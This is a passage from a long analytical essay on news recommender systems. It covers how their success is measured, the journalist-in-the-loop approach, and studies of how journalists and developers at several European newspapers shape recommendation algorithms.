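These figures probably reflect real gains, but they don't show that software has better news judgement. The entry gives no sample sizes or test periods. Removing stories a reader has already seen gives the software an advantage, as it did at VG, over an item that an editor leaves in place for everyone. A boosted story also moves up the page, so some of its extra clicks presumably come from its new position.

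Schibsted's figures for Aftenposten, which GXpress reported in December 2025, are also company results. During 2024, the newspaper raised the weight of collaborative filtering from 20% to 40%. The click-through rate on automatically placed items rose by 23.5% in a year, compared with 3.6% the year before. Among logged-in readers without a subscription, it rose by 57.9%. These figures compare different years, so changes in the news, the design or the audience may account for part of the rise.

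Schibsted also gave a good reason not to rank by total clicks. Aftenposten's average reader is a 55-year-old man, so a ranking based on everyone's clicks favours what men of that age like. Good journalism for younger people then rarely appears, and so gets few clicks. With the more personal ranking, the click-through rate rose by 29.2% among what Schibsted calls its young target audience.

In a separate test, Schibsted compared a 35% weight for collaborative filtering with none. Displays rose by 24.3% for articles on history, 21.7% for parenting and 16.7% for health and fitness. The published figures include only topics that gained. Unless readers scrolled much further, other topics must have lost displays, and an editor would want to know which. Politics was among the topics that lost displays in the 2023–24 experiment.

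Even an accurate click-through rate can mislead. In that earlier experiment, the rate rose by 14.6%, from 52.4% to 60.1%, when the ranking became partly personalized. But average clicks per subscriber rose by only 1.2%, from 11.8 to 11.9. Average displays fell by 11.7%, from 22.5 to 19.8, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase in the rate.

Holzleitner and colleagues interpret the fall as a benefit, because people found something to read with less scrolling. They also found no sign of clickbait, since under both rankings readers abandoned 1.5% of the articles they opened. But people who scroll less also see fewer headlines, and may miss news they ought to know about, such as a budget vote. The click-through rate does not reflect the importance of the headlines they miss.

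### Equal accuracy, different news

A competition with data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet provides the clearest evidence that clicks can't determine what a good selection is. In the competition, 145 teams tried to predict which articles people had clicked in the spring of 2023 (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024, *RecSys Challenge 2024*). The data covers more than a million users and 125,000 articles (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024, *EB-NeRD*).

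The organisers ranked the teams by AUC, the probability that a system ranks a clicked article above one the reader saw but didn't click. Random guessing scores about 50%, and always favouring the most-clicked articles scored 60%. The two best teams reached 89% and 88%.

The organisers then had the systems choose five articles for each of 200,000 users from the same 250 new ones. The two best systems produced very different selections:

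| Team | AUC | News | Entertainment | Music | Share of the 250 articles that reached anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| :D (winner) | 89% | 42% | 5% | 2% | 63% |
| BlackPearl (runner-up) | 88% | 4% | 36% | 33% | 32% |

A newspaper that judged the two systems only by clicks would have almost no reason to prefer either, though an editor would see immediately that they would produce different newspapers. If nobody looked at the articles before choosing a system, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy could decide what kind of newspaper readers get.

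The systems also recommended different news to men and women. Among the 32 most accurate entries, sport's share of recommendations was on average 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and entertainment's share was 2.6 points higher. Such a system may be predicting people's habits correctly, but a newsroom still has to decide whether it wants to give women less sports news.

The accuracy scores overstated how well the systems would do in live use because the inputs included information from the future, as in the test of the fuzzy model on Ekstra Bladet's data. Without that information, a version of the winning system fell from 89% to 77%, and the runner-up fell from 88% to 82%. The teams ran these checks in different ways, so the figures do not show that the runner-up was better. FD also saw a drop, from an nDCG of 0.71 on recorded clicks to about 0.5 in its live test.

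The dataset also retains position bias, even though its makers shuffled the articles in each log entry to remove it. Readers chose from a page where some articles were more prominent, and the recorded clicks still reflect that. Shuffling only prevents a model from learning that the first article in the list usually gets the click. Losing the original order would also make it harder for researchers to correct for the bias.

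Kruse and colleagues say that their measures of diversity and coverage come from information retrieval research and may not capture what matters most in news. They call for new measures that relate to a newspaper's editorial mission and its role in democracy. They also note that a fixed list of 250 articles can't show how someone's reading changes over months.

### Editors' feedback and readers' knowledge

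One alternative is to measure how well software agrees with editors. *Incorporating Editorial Feedback in the Evaluation of News Recommender Systems* (2024) describes such a test at TV 2, a large commercial broadcaster in Norway. The researchers converted the text of each article into a list of numbers, had software find the articles with the most similar numbers, and checked the results against data on which articles TV 2's editors considered related. They tried this with titles, introductions, body text and full articles, and called the results promising.

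Testing against editors' feedback can catch mistakes that a test based on clicks would miss. Many people might click on a link from the report of the synagogue attack to the item about Holocaust Memorial Day, and a test based on clicks would then count the link as a success even if no editor considered the two articles related.

But agreement with editors is a limited goal. Software that copies editors perfectly also copies their blind spots, such as a neglected village or age group. Measuring agreement gives the software no credit for good connections that the editors missed. The task in the TV 2 test, linking articles, is also easier than deciding how important each one is. And since editors often disagree, as they did in the news exchange experiment, a fair test would need several editors' judgements.

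Neither clicks nor editors' approval can show whether readers were well informed. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, warns that clicks capture only part of people's attention and that logs do not record everything they see. Someone who reads the headline "Parliament rejects budget" learns the main fact without clicking, but a click-through rate counts this as a failure. It counts any click as a success, even if the reader opened the article by accident and remembers nothing.

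None of these studies tested what readers knew. A newsroom could test this by randomly assigning readers to two groups, showing each group a different version of the front page, and asking them a week later whether the budget passed and what the surveillance ruling allows the police to do. Readers also learn the news elsewhere, but random assignment should make that about equal in both groups. To choose the questions, the editors would have to decide what readers ought to know.

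## The journalist-in-the-loop approach

The journalist-in-the-loop approach gives journalists a part in deciding what a recommender should achieve, which has to be settled before anyone can measure whether it succeeds. It also keeps them involved once the software is running. Journalists would help to design the system, whereas pins, ratings and rules alone only let them influence one that other people designed.

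### Where the phrase comes from

No single author seems to have coined the term "journalist-in-the-loop" for news recommenders. The best starting point is *When Worlds Collide* (2023), for which Eliza Mitova and colleagues conducted 32 interviews at ten news organisations in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Bastian and colleagues, in their 2026 handbook chapter, credit the study with identifying ways of "keeping journalists in the algorithmic loop", along with mechanisms for overriding a recommender or influencing how it weighs articles. These are practices newsrooms were using or considering, not a worked-out method.

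The interviews were part of a joint project of the universities of Zurich and Amsterdam, which also surveyed readers in five countries. In *The role of news recommender systems in digital democracies*, which summarises the project's advice, Mitova, Blassnig and colleagues recommend regular, institutionalised exchange between IT, editorial and business staff, and recommenders that follow journalistic criteria such as relevance and diversity. They also report that journalists rarely took a direct part in decisions about this technology.

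Three years later, by contrast, Kareem and colleagues found that editors played a central role in shaping the recommender at every organisation they studied except the two news aggregators. Both findings can be true, because a senior editor can define a newspaper's values while its reporters have no say. It therefore matters which journalists are in the loop.

The phrase "journalist-in-the-loop" was used earlier in another field, the analysis of rumours on social media. *Journalist-in-the-Loop* (Karmakharm, Aletras and Bontcheva, 2019) presented a rumour analysis tool that learns from journalists' feedback on individual posts. INMA's *How supervised learning of recommendation algorithms adds a human touch* describes a New York Times project in similar terms, as putting editors "in the loop of the recommender system". The concern behind the approach goes back at least to a 2018 symposium in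 Amsterdam, where journalists, editors, technologists and academics discussed which values personalised news should promote, as reported by Van Drunen, Helberger and colleagues in *Using artificial intelligence in news intelligently towards responsible algorithmic journalism*.

### How it differs from related ideas

"Human in the loop" describes any arrangement in which a person checks or corrects what software does. Gartry found that most news companies keep a human in the loop when they personalise news, but that person may be an engineer who watches a dashboard for crashes. The journalist-in-the-loop approach requires the person to be a journalist, because the aim is to apply journalism's norms, and it extends the role to design. Journalists help decide what a tool is for, which goes beyond tasks such as labelling posts to make a rumour tool more accurate.

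Value-sensitive design means building stated human values into a technology throughout its development. Engineers could do this from a code of ethics without consulting journalists, and could consider the work finished at launch. It overlaps with the journalist-in-the-loop approach when journalists choose the values and keep checking whether the software reflects them.

Reader control is separate from editorial control but can affect it. Media professionals in one interview study distinguished three forms of reader control: control over one's data, the right to opt out of personalisation, and influence over the recommendations themselves. Control over data takes little control away from editors, and opting out may even strengthen editorial control if it returns the reader to a page that editors arranged for everyone. Only influence over recommendations lets readers overrule an editor's view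 of what matters.

### Development: three questions

Bastian and colleagues argue that newsrooms should build journalistic approaches into an algorithm from the beginning. They organise the design around three questions, each with a specific decision for journalists to make.

The first decision is which features of articles and readers the algorithm should consider. Article features include topic and style, and reader features include interests and demographics. A developer can test whether adding a reader's gender improves the click forecast, but can't use that test to decide whether the newspaper ought to show women less sport. Journalists may also notice that a feature is missing. If they want the software to favour the paper's own investigations over rewritten agency copy, someone has to record which articles are which.

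The second question is how to weigh the features. Software often learns the weights from data, but Bastian and colleagues think it may be desirable to give journalists some influence over them. Journalists can say how they want particular stories to rank, and a developer can work out the weights needed to produce that ranking.

Take the constructed formula from the section on ratings, and suppose the surveillance ruling and the celebrity divorce appear at the same moment. The ruling has a news value of 5 and a half-life of 24 hours, and the divorce has a news value of 1 and a half-life of 6 hours. With the original weight of 0.10, the ruling stays ahead for about 16 hours. If the editors want it ahead for a full day, the weight w must satisfy:

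0.02 + w × 0.5 > 0.08 + w × 0.2 × 0.0625

This gives a weight of at least 0.123. The new weight would apply to every article on the site, and one well-chosen pair of stories can produce a bad weight, so the editors should look at several complete pages before they agree to it.

The last question is what the algorithm should optimise for. Clicks are the traditional answer, but an organisation that pursues them too narrowly may damage its reputation in the long run. Journalists can't settle this alone, since a private publisher also has to earn money. But they can set conditions, such as letting the software maximise reading time only if every regular reader sees the day's main story.

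Journalists can take part in a discussion like this because people can write down a ranking formula and argue about it. This would be harder with a large language model, which Bastian and colleagues describe as ultimately a black box, even though its users can adjust their instructions.

### Daily practice

After launch, journalists rate articles, correct tags, override bad placements and review what the software has been showing people. On a personalised site, an editor's own front page is a poor guide to what other readers see. Bastian and colleagues point to algorithm audits, in which automated accounts imitate different kinds of readers and record what they are shown. An editor could use an audit to check whether someone who reads only about football was ever shown coverage of the budget vote.

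The remaining task is to report the software's failures to its developers. Otherwise, an editor can correct the same mistake every week and the software will keep making it.

### From a complaint to a changed rule

In a hypothetical case, a newspaper reports that prosecutors have charged a local accountant with fraud, and 40,000 readers open the story. Three months later a court acquits him. The court reporter gives the acquittal a news value of 2 because the case is routine, and the software predicts few clicks. A week later the accountant phones the reporter to say that his clients still believe he is awaiting trial.

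The reporter forwards the complaint to the developers with links to both articles. A developer checks the logs and finds that the acquittal appeared on the front page for only 6,000 of the 40,000 people who had read about the charge. The software had worked as designed. It had no data connecting the two stories, and a system that optimises for clicks is not rewarded for showing readers how a case ended.

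An editor considers pinning a story about an acquittal to the top of the page. A reporter objects that this would introduce the accusation to thousands of people who had never heard of it. The readers who need the story are the ones who read about the charge. Personalisation can direct it to them, so in this case it serves a journalistic norm better than a common front page would.

The reporter, the editor and the developer therefore draft a rule that anyone who opened a report of a criminal charge should see the outcome among the first six stories on their next visit. Their first version matches articles by the defendant's name. When they try it on old court stories, it links articles about two different men with the same name, so readers would have thought the wrong man had been acquitted. They switch to matching by case number, which reporters must now enter with every court story.

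If 30,000 of the original readers return within a week, the rule raises the share who see the acquittal story from 15% to 75%. If that story gets 0.02 clicks per display and replaces one that would have got 0.05, showing it once to the additional 24,000 people means about 720 fewer clicks. The editor accepts this loss, and the team records the rule, the reason for it and a date for checking whether reporters are entering the case numbers.

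The rule can't reach readers whom the site doesn't recognise, or those who saw only the headline about the charge. It also uses people's reading histories in a way they may not expect. But the development team probably wouldn't have thought of it, because click data gave no sign of a problem. The newspaper needed a reporter who knew what it owed the accountant and a developer who could find out which articles each reader had opened.

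### What practitioners at two newspapers wanted

The most detailed evidence on journalists' values comes from Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh (2021), in *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA*. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 17 people at FD, the Dutch business newspaper, and Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a Swiss daily. Seven were journalists, all from FD, and the other ten were data scientists, product managers or owners, and user-experience researchers from the two papers.

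The interviewer first asked an open question about which values a recommender should reflect. Each interviewee then received 34 cards, each naming one value, and picked the most important. Twenty-four of the cards concerned the news organisation and its work, with values such as fairness, depth and editorial autonomy. The other ten concerned the audience, with values such as privacy, usability and surprise. The values that most interviewees treated as central were transparency, diversity, editorial autonomy, a broad range of information, personal relevance, usability and surprise.

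A case from FD is a stronger argument for involving journalists than any ranking of cards. The newspaper had a solid investigation into misconduct by the chief executive of a large Dutch company. The staff thought it important to publish, but some doubted whether the harm to the man would be proportionate. In print, they could place such a story less prominently or leave out the large photograph. One journalist couldn't see how a recommender would take that concern into account, since readers find such stories very interesting.

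Editors can't express that judgement with a single news value. A high rating would push the story to the top, and a low one would misstate its importance and might bury it. They would need a separate setting, such as a highest permitted position, so that the story could appear fourth but never first. Developers could easily build this, but they would first have to hear about the problem.

The journalists also saw a risk in how software learns. One worried that it would recommend in-depth articles less often because fewer people read them. A data scientist said the system should ideally account for the time of reading, since the same person might prefer speed on a weekday but depth on a Saturday afternoon.

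This shows that practitioners cared about professional values and could explain why software might miss them, but not that involving them leads to a better recommender. People given cards listing admirable values will probably endorse quite a few. Because no journalists from NZZ took part, differences between journalists and technical staff may partly reflect differences between the newspapers.

Lu and colleagues describe how FD's developers, data scientists and journalists held their own interviews and meetings after the study. They decided that the recommender should offer fresh articles and be able to surprise people, two values they considered both important and technically feasible. The newspaper then tested only freshness, because it was feasible to measure and unlikely to make the recommendations much worse. A study with 34 values on cards thus led to one extra term in a formula, the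 freshness bonus, and technical limits on measurement influenced that outcome as much as the journalists' wishes did.

NZZ took a more direct approach by creating a measure called "editorial relevance" and combining it with personal relevance in its recommendation algorithm. Its team explained in an article for INMA that software had difficulty defining which stories were relevant to every reader, whereas the paper's journalists already knew this when they wrote the stories.

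### Inside the BBC

In *A Question of Design*, Gutierrez Lopez, Porlezza and colleagues (2022) studied how new tools fit into journalists' work. Between September 2019 and April 2020, they interviewed or observed 11 journalists and editors and five technologists at the BBC. They also interviewed six journalists and editors at The Times in London. Most of the study concerns tools for gathering news, and only two of the technologists worked on recommenders.

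The most relevant evidence came from two people, one of whom led the data science for the BBC's recommendations. That person said the team worked closely with editorial staff to define rules. The team was also preparing a checklist of machine-learning principles for a public service broadcaster. In some cases it had chosen technically weaker models because they complied better with the BBC's values. Giving up performance for those values is a stronger sign of editorial influence than a statement of principles. The study doesn't say how much performance the BBC gave up or whether audiences noticed.

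An editorial lead compared machine learning to a centaur, in which the horse provides the power and the human part makes the decisions about the most problematic content. The comparison suits daily practice, but it leaves out development, when people decide what the system should aim to do.

Technologists and journalists agreed that human judgement had to remain part of complex decisions. The researchers relied mainly on the technologists' accounts and warned that these might be over-represented. This matters because people who build tools for journalists have good reason to say they respect journalism.

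### Journalists as users of recommenders

Recommender researchers usually mean readers when they write about users. In *It's just a robot that looks at numbers*, Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues (2023) propose treating journalists as "first-class users" too. They compare journalists with advertisers, who can already tell a system which audience they want and how much they will pay to reach it. Journalists have no similar way to specify an audience, and bidding for readers would be a bad model for public service journalism.

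Their workshop paper sets out five research questions:

- What control do journalists want over the recommendation of their work?
- What data do they need to understand how the system treats it?
- How can the system avoid rewarding journalists who misstate their preferences?
- How should it balance journalistic aims against goals such as personalisation?
- How can it explain the result to readers?

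The researchers also interviewed nine journalists from publications in Colorado and Texas, several of whom felt powerless. One said that when a carefully reported article attracted few readers, they would rewrite the headline, adjust the story for search engines and send alerts at different times. Another worry was that readers assume "top stories" are the most important ones. These complaints mostly seem to concern outside platforms such as Google, where a journalist has far less influence than at a newspaper with its own recommender. Some of the journalists wanted a say in how algorithms select news, but the interviews did not establish what effect that would have.

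The paper suggests a mechanism based on voting. Each software agent represents a different aim and tracks how well recent recommendations have served it. The system selects an agent when its aim has fallen behind and the reader seems likely to respond. The recommender and the selected agents then rank the articles, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

In a constructed example with three stories, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none.

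| Story | Recommender's ballot | Public-affairs agent's ballot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football transfer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Surveillance ruling | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Celebrity divorce | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent moves the ruling from last place to second. If readers have recently been shown plenty of public affairs news, the system leaves the agent out and keeps the recommender's order.

The same example shows why the question about misstated preferences is difficult. Suppose journalists control the agent's ballot and dishonestly place the divorce above the football transfer. All three stories then get two points, and the ruling has a chance of coming first. Journalists who know how the votes add up can gain by lying about a story they don't care about. Holzleitner and colleagues recommend regular monitoring of the data so that journalists can't manipulate the system for short-term gains.

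Alaqabawy and colleagues planned to study such questions on POPROX, the platform that now sends personalised AP stories. Higley and colleagues still describe the effect of algorithms on journalistic values as something POPROX can be used to explore. None of these studies compares a recommender that journalists helped design with one built without them, so the case for the approach rests on plausible reasoning and individual examples.

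### Objections and replies

Journalists disagree about what they value. At FD, some saw a duty to give everyone an overview of the news, while a product owner said the newspaper had no public role and served a very specific audience. One journalist compared cultural plurality to hiring quotas and doubted that it would produce the best stories. Staff also understood trust differently. Data scientists associated it with careful handling of data, user-experience researchers with transparency, and journalists with the quality of the reporting.

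But if journalists are left out, whoever writes the formula settles these disagreements, possibly without noticing. Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI*, argue that a list of values is only a first step, and that organisations also need to decide what the values are for and how to balance them when they conflict. In practice this probably means a named editor has to make the final decision and give reasons for it. Van Es and Nguyen (2026), in *Balancing Needs and Values*, used workshops and interviews to examine such trade-offs at a large Dutch news platform.

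Time is a more practical problem. If eight journalists each spend two hours a fortnight reviewing recommendations and meeting developers, the newsroom loses eight hours of reporting a week, about a fifth of a full-time job. Few will volunteer if the tools are awkward to use. A BBC journalist preferred tools with simple step-by-step instructions to a training session that would take her off the rota for two hours. A technologist there said very few journalists had time even to get a login and learn a new system.

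A very simple transcription tool spread through the BBC newsroom because it was useful and took little effort. A button for reporting bad recommendations, placed in the software journalists already use, might spread the same way. Involving journalists in design decisions takes more preparation. *Action research at the BBC* describes workshop exercises and a reusable toolkit, with storyboards and pictures of familiar tools with new AI functions, to help journalists judge such systems. A small rotating group could do most of this work, although journalists who already like technology will tend to be the ones who join.

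Some critics might accept the cost but still doubt that journalists' judgement deserves more influence. A BBC editor admitted that editors have preconceived notions of what a story is, and hoped that public service algorithms could broaden their choices. If a newsroom has neglected a suburb for 20 years, its journalists may build that neglect into the software.

This objection is serious, and the approach has no complete answer to it. A preference written down as a rule is at least easier for other people to challenge than an editor's instinct. Newsrooms can also use evidence from readers. In the Zurich–Amsterdam project's survey, Mitova and colleagues found that people rated recommendations based on their own past reading slightly above recommendations from journalists, but preferred journalists to select political and local news. That is a reason to give journalists' norms the most weight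 in those subjects and readers' habits more weight in sport and entertainment.

Many small newsrooms buy recommenders that they can't redesign. Helberger and colleagues warn that publishers without a clear idea of what they want from AI are vulnerable to companies selling expensive technical fixes. The problem is worse in much of the Global South, where, according to Bastian and colleagues' 2026 chapter, many news organisations have few resources and depend on tools from elsewhere.

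A newsroom that can't redesign a system can ask the three design questions before it signs the contract. Can the newsroom add its own data about articles, such as a case number or a highest permitted position? Can it see and change the weight of that data? What does the system optimise for, and can the customer choose something else? Several small papers could ask together, which would make them harder for a supplier to ignore. If the supplier refuses, the journalists can still correct individual pages every day, but the accountant's clients will keep missing the acquittal unless someone remembers to intervene.

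## How journalists and developers work together in practice

In the example of the acquitted accountant, a reporter, an editor and a developer wrote a rule together. Researchers who have watched news organisations build recommenders have seldom seen such a group. Jannie Møller Hartley, a former journalist who studies newsrooms, expected to observe journalists when she began fieldwork on personalisation in 2019. She hardly met any at the workshops and project meetings she attended, she recalled in Nordmedia Network's *You Are Also Part of Baking the Cake*. Other parts of the organisation were doing the development work.

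### Who was in the room

Hartley and Anna Schjøtt Hansen followed a project at a large regional Danish publisher, which they call MedieHuset to protect the staff. *Designing What's News* (Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley, 2021) describes the first workshop, where participants drew the system they had in mind. Most came from IT development and data analysis, and their finished drawing had no editors or journalists in it. When the researchers asked about this, someone stuck a Post-it note labelled "journalist" in the corner.

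The idea for the project came from the editorial side, but only two editors took part. The team talked several times about involving local editors and reporters but kept postponing it, partly because nobody knew when or how to include them. It eventually decided to wait until it had something finished to show, by which time it would already have made most of the choices a reporter might have questioned.

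*The Algorithmic Gut Feeling* (Hartley and Bonde Thylstrup, 2024) reports something similar at the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, based on more than 350 hours of observation between February and November 2022. The developers sat one floor above the newsroom. The marketing department was more involved in development than the editorial department, and the researchers never saw a journalist come upstairs to ask the data scientists about their work.

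This fits poorly with the 2026 interviews with engineers, in which editors were central at almost every organisation. Practice may have improved since the fieldwork, but part of the difference probably comes from the method. An engineer who says the team works closely with editors may be thinking of one editor, whereas a researcher who sits in on the meetings can count how many editors attend. Mitova and colleagues noticed a related problem in their interviews in the Netherlands and Switzerland. They often heard that there were no serious conflicts over recommenders, but mainly from people who had little contact with the other side.

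### Three ideas of good work

*When Worlds Collide*, based on 32 of those interviews at ten organisations, explains the conflicts through "institutional logics", meaning the assumptions about good work that people take from their profession or industry. It distinguishes journalistic, market and tech logics. A journalist might ask whether the public needs to know about the surveillance ruling from the example page, a marketing manager whether it will sell subscriptions, and a data scientist whether the model correctly predicted who would click. All three would accept news of an invasion at the top of the page, but they could easily disagree about the ruling.

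The tension was usually between giving users what they want and keeping to journalistic values, though Mitova and colleagues point out that the two can be compatible. Several interviewees said that editors and technologists lacked a common language, and one called them "different species". The interviewees said this without malice and agreed that everyone in the company was working towards the same goal.

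*A Balancing Act* (Blassnig, Strikovic and colleagues, 2025) draws on 36 interviews from the same two countries. The whole team behind *When Worlds Collide* also worked on this study, and the interviews very probably overlap, so it would be wrong to add the 36 to the 32. Among other things, the interviewees worried about losing editorial control and a common basis for discussion. They were convinced that their readers expect to get all the information the editors consider essential. They also described a balancing act between following other news organisations and setting themselves apart from them and from the platforms. Pressure to adopt a recommender can therefore come from outside the newsroom, before it has decided what it wants one for.

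A short paper from the same project, *A complex interplay* (2024), compares the views of the 36 professionals with survey responses from 5,079 people in five countries. The professionals tended to overestimate how much readers want recommenders. For the home page, readers on average preferred stories selected by hand. An editor could cite that finding when colleagues argue that readers expect recommenders, a claim that is hard to answer without data.

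Interviews like these are useful for learning how people understand a conflict, but they can't establish who won it. Most of the organisations were still planning or experimenting, so interviewees were often describing systems that hardly existed. Journalists seldom took part in the decisions, so those who could describe them first-hand were mostly managers and technical staff.

### What data workers mean by news

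Journalists often call their news judgement a gut feeling, because they find it hard to explain why one story matters more than another. Hartley and Bonde Thylstrup argue that the data workers at Ekstra Bladet had developed a gut feeling of their own. It came partly from data science and partly from what they had picked up about journalism, and some of the meaning changed along the way:

| Idea | What it usually means to journalists | What it became in the data work |
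|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Sound sources, correct facts, objectivity | Accurate models and unbiased data |
| Relevance | Importance to the public, along with readers' interests | A correct prediction of what a user wants |
| The right mix | A balance that suits the newspaper's profile and purpose | A share of each topic, such as a maximum percentage of crime |

The newspaper employed two annotators, who labelled articles so the software could learn to recognise topics. They didn't know what belonged in the category called "news", since in a sense everything in a newspaper is news. They thought a journalist's definition would be useful, but they never asked for one. One of them suggested this was because the newsroom was on another floor.

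The annotators settled on defining news as articles that present a new development in a case. A report on the surveillance ruling fits that definition, but an explainer a week later on what the police may now do with people's phones might not. If editors then asked for half of every reader's page to be news, that half would be chosen by the annotators' definition, and the editors might never find out that it differed from their own.

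The team based its list of topics on a standard list made for the advertising industry, combined it with one from a news industry body and added its own categories. After consulting the marketing department, it deleted many small categories, including one for beekeepers. The project manager asked whether the reasons were editorial or commercial, and a data scientist replied that they were mainly pragmatic. Few readers will miss the beekeeping category, but editors can't write rules about topics the software no longer recognises, and the next small category to be deleted might cover a minority language or a remote municipality.

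This happened even though the people involved cared about the ethics of their work. When the annotators noticed that the model classified men's football as football but not women's, they began correcting the model more actively. A data scientist who had previously worked on hearing aids said people had talked less about ethics in that job. Hartley and Bonde Thylstrup saw strong ideals of serving the public in the daily work, although this was one of the most commercial news organisations in Denmark.

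Because the researchers sat with the developers, their study is strong on how data workers think but has little on the newsroom, including how journalists received the finished systems. The project was also unusual in that a research foundation paid for part of it and its head also worked part-time at a university, which left more room for such discussions. Hartley and Bonde Thylstrup suspect that projects without a research component will have less friction but may take less account of journalism.

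### Turning timeliness and localness into code

The editors at MedieHuset had difficulty because they had never needed to define some of their most important values. Its websites ran mainly in chronological order, and an editor gave each article a value from 1 to 6 that determined its place. Old articles moved down automatically. The new system used collaborative filtering, so it could recommend an old article simply because similar readers had liked it. An editor the researchers call Carl said a news site couldn't have "ancient content".

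The team therefore needed a lifetime for each article. Chris, a data scientist, suggested calculating it from reader traffic. Carl wanted journalists to set it, because readers can keep clicking on an article after it has stopped being useful. Chris replied that journalists might give their own articles long lifetimes to collect more views. Either method would have been easy to code. The two men disagreed, with good reasons on both sides, about whose judgement to trust.

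Neither proposal could fully replace the work of editors, who judge each article against the day's other news. Yesterday's budget vote may still deserve a good place on a quiet Sunday, but not on the morning after an earthquake. A 24-hour lifetime, fixed when the article appears, doesn't take the other news into account.

Local news caused similar trouble. MedieHuset considered supporting local democracy part of its mission, and hoped personalisation would help local stories that otherwise disappeared among the shared content on its large regional sites. Carl used a spreadsheet of test results to compare what people had read with what the algorithm recommended. He was pleased with the match, but people who had read a lot of sport were also recommended a lot of sport. He suggested a filter that would make half the content local.

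On a page of ten articles, five reports on local football would satisfy that filter even if the council meeting was missing. Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley similarly write that the standard would cover how much local content people got but perhaps not what type. Editors had been able to keep discussing the right mix throughout the day, but now they had to choose one number for every reader and every day.

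The chief editor, John, found the change hard to grasp. He asked how the staff were supposed to relate to the news flow "if we cannot see what anyone is seeing".

The fieldwork ran from May 2019 to September 2020 and included workshops, weekly status meetings, steering committee meetings and eight long interviews. That makes it good evidence of how the team reached its decisions, though the researchers could attend only online after the pandemic began. It covers the system's development but not its use, so it can't show whether the filters worked. The study also includes little from readers or from the local editors and reporters whom the team had left out.

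### Decisions that journalists won

A simple test of influence is whether the outcome would have changed if the newsroom had said no. In several cases it would have.

MedieHuset's editors kept the top positions for themselves. John did not want "1.1 million different editions", and Carl gave the example of an incident at one school that might matter to schools across the region. They didn't trust the algorithm to recognise such a story. When Covid-19 arrived, the editors said they would have to turn the algorithm off in such a crisis.

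Ekstra Bladet's developers had instructions not to let the recommender suggest "sex and relationship" content. One data scientist found this inconsistent, because the newspaper still published such articles and should be willing to stand by them. He also thought readers would be "crazy for it", but the instruction stayed in place. The exception for "page9" that the fuzzy model learned from the newspaper's clicks suggests what might have happened without the instruction. The name presumably refers to Page 9, the newspaper's version of the topless photographs on Page 3 of British tabloids.

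Cassandre Burnier of the Université Libre de Bruxelles spent three years observing two French-language press groups in Belgium, and describes her findings in an article on Boursorama. One project was to replace the manual selection in a daily newsletter with recommendations based on each subscriber's reading. The deputy editor-in-chief agreed on condition that the newsroom kept control of the order of importance. The algorithm could add suggestions but not decide the overall structure.

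In all three cases, journalists set limits around the ranking but had much less say over the ranking itself. At MedieHuset, the data scientists chose the input data, which Chris described as "a little off the shelf" because it was clicks and reading times that the company was already collecting. The editors were involved but rarely questioned the choice. At Ekstra Bladet, the annotators defined news without input from the newsroom.

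Editors probably find it easier to get a limit accepted because they can state it in one sentence and check it by looking at the page. The choice of input data is harder to argue about, and its effects only appear later.

### Consulted without influence

In another of the Belgian projects, the newsroom took part but had almost no influence. The plan was to score every online article by comparing its reading time with its length. The data team and the marketing department chose the parameters together, including the length of the headline and whether it contained numbers or certain strong words. The head of data insisted that the newsroom take part, and it sent one person, who admitted that the material was too abstract for them to know what leverage they had in the discussion.

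At one meeting, the managing director imagined using the score to tell newsrooms that they had produced 35 engaging articles in a month when they should have produced 50, and asking them to correct this. The company had not started using the score during Burnier's fieldwork.

A concrete example might have helped the newsroom's representative. Suppose people read 200 words a minute, and the newspaper publishes these two articles:

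| Article | Length | Time needed | Average time spent | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal budget | 1,200 words | 6 min | 2 min 30 s | 42% |
| Celebrity divorce | 200 words | 1 min | 45 s | 75% |

The divorce story scores much higher when the measure is the share read, but the budget report scores more than three times as high when the measure is time spent. These figures are invented and the Belgian formula was probably more complicated, but an editor can see what is at stake in choosing between the two measures without any training in statistics.

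Burnier was present long enough to see choices that become invisible once a system is running. She found that journalists still take part in the process but negotiate from a weak position, often as a single voice against teams that know how the calculation works. She followed the data professionals in their daily work, so her article covers their side more fully than the reporters'. It is a short account for general readers and doesn't include the number of interviews.

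### Steering groups and go-betweens

Lynge Asbjørn Møller, who had earlier counted the recommenders at Scandinavian dailies, looked for arrangements that could close this gap. *Bridging the Tech-Editorial Gap* (2023) examines how two Scandinavian news organisations developed and used recommenders. Developers and data scientists were powerful in both. Their focus on performance clashed with journalists' assumptions, which delayed the introduction of the technology.

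Steering groups and "bridging employees" helped balance technical, commercial and editorial concerns. Mitova and colleagues found the same kind of go-between in the Netherlands and Switzerland, often a product manager or an IT employee with a background in journalism. Organisations there also held round tables, presentations, question-and-answer sessions and joint brainstorming.

A steering group can approve a recommender or send it back, so an editor with a real vote in the group has influence. A round table lets people explain themselves, which may prevent a quarrel, but the developers don't have to change anything afterwards. Having a steering group isn't enough on its own, though. MedieHuset had a steering committee, and its data scientists' choices still went largely unquestioned.

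At Ekstra Bladet, the project manager acted as a go-between, often judging the test results and connecting the newspaper's editorial goals with the models. In meetings, the team discussed whether a model was giving readers too much crime or too much erotic content. These discussions are clearly better than none, but developers who can put every editorial question to one colleague have little reason to ask a journalist. The newsroom's influence then depends on how well that colleague understands it and on whether they stay in the job.

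Møller found little sustained collaboration between journalists and data scientists, despite the go-betweens. He recommends that their daily work overlap and that they share long-term business objectives. That could work well where the goal is to keep subscribers for years, since a newspaper that misses important news may lose their trust. It would do less for a story with little long-term commercial value, such as a budget vote in a municipality with few subscribers. Both cases come from Scandinavia, and two organisations are too few to show that a steering group leads to a better recommender.

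Based on 11 interviews with professionals, *We're in this together* describes the design of a news recommender as a negotiation among editors, executives, technologists and users. That seems right, though users rarely attend the meetings, and the other groups mostly speak for them, using click data or experience.

### Why business goals come first

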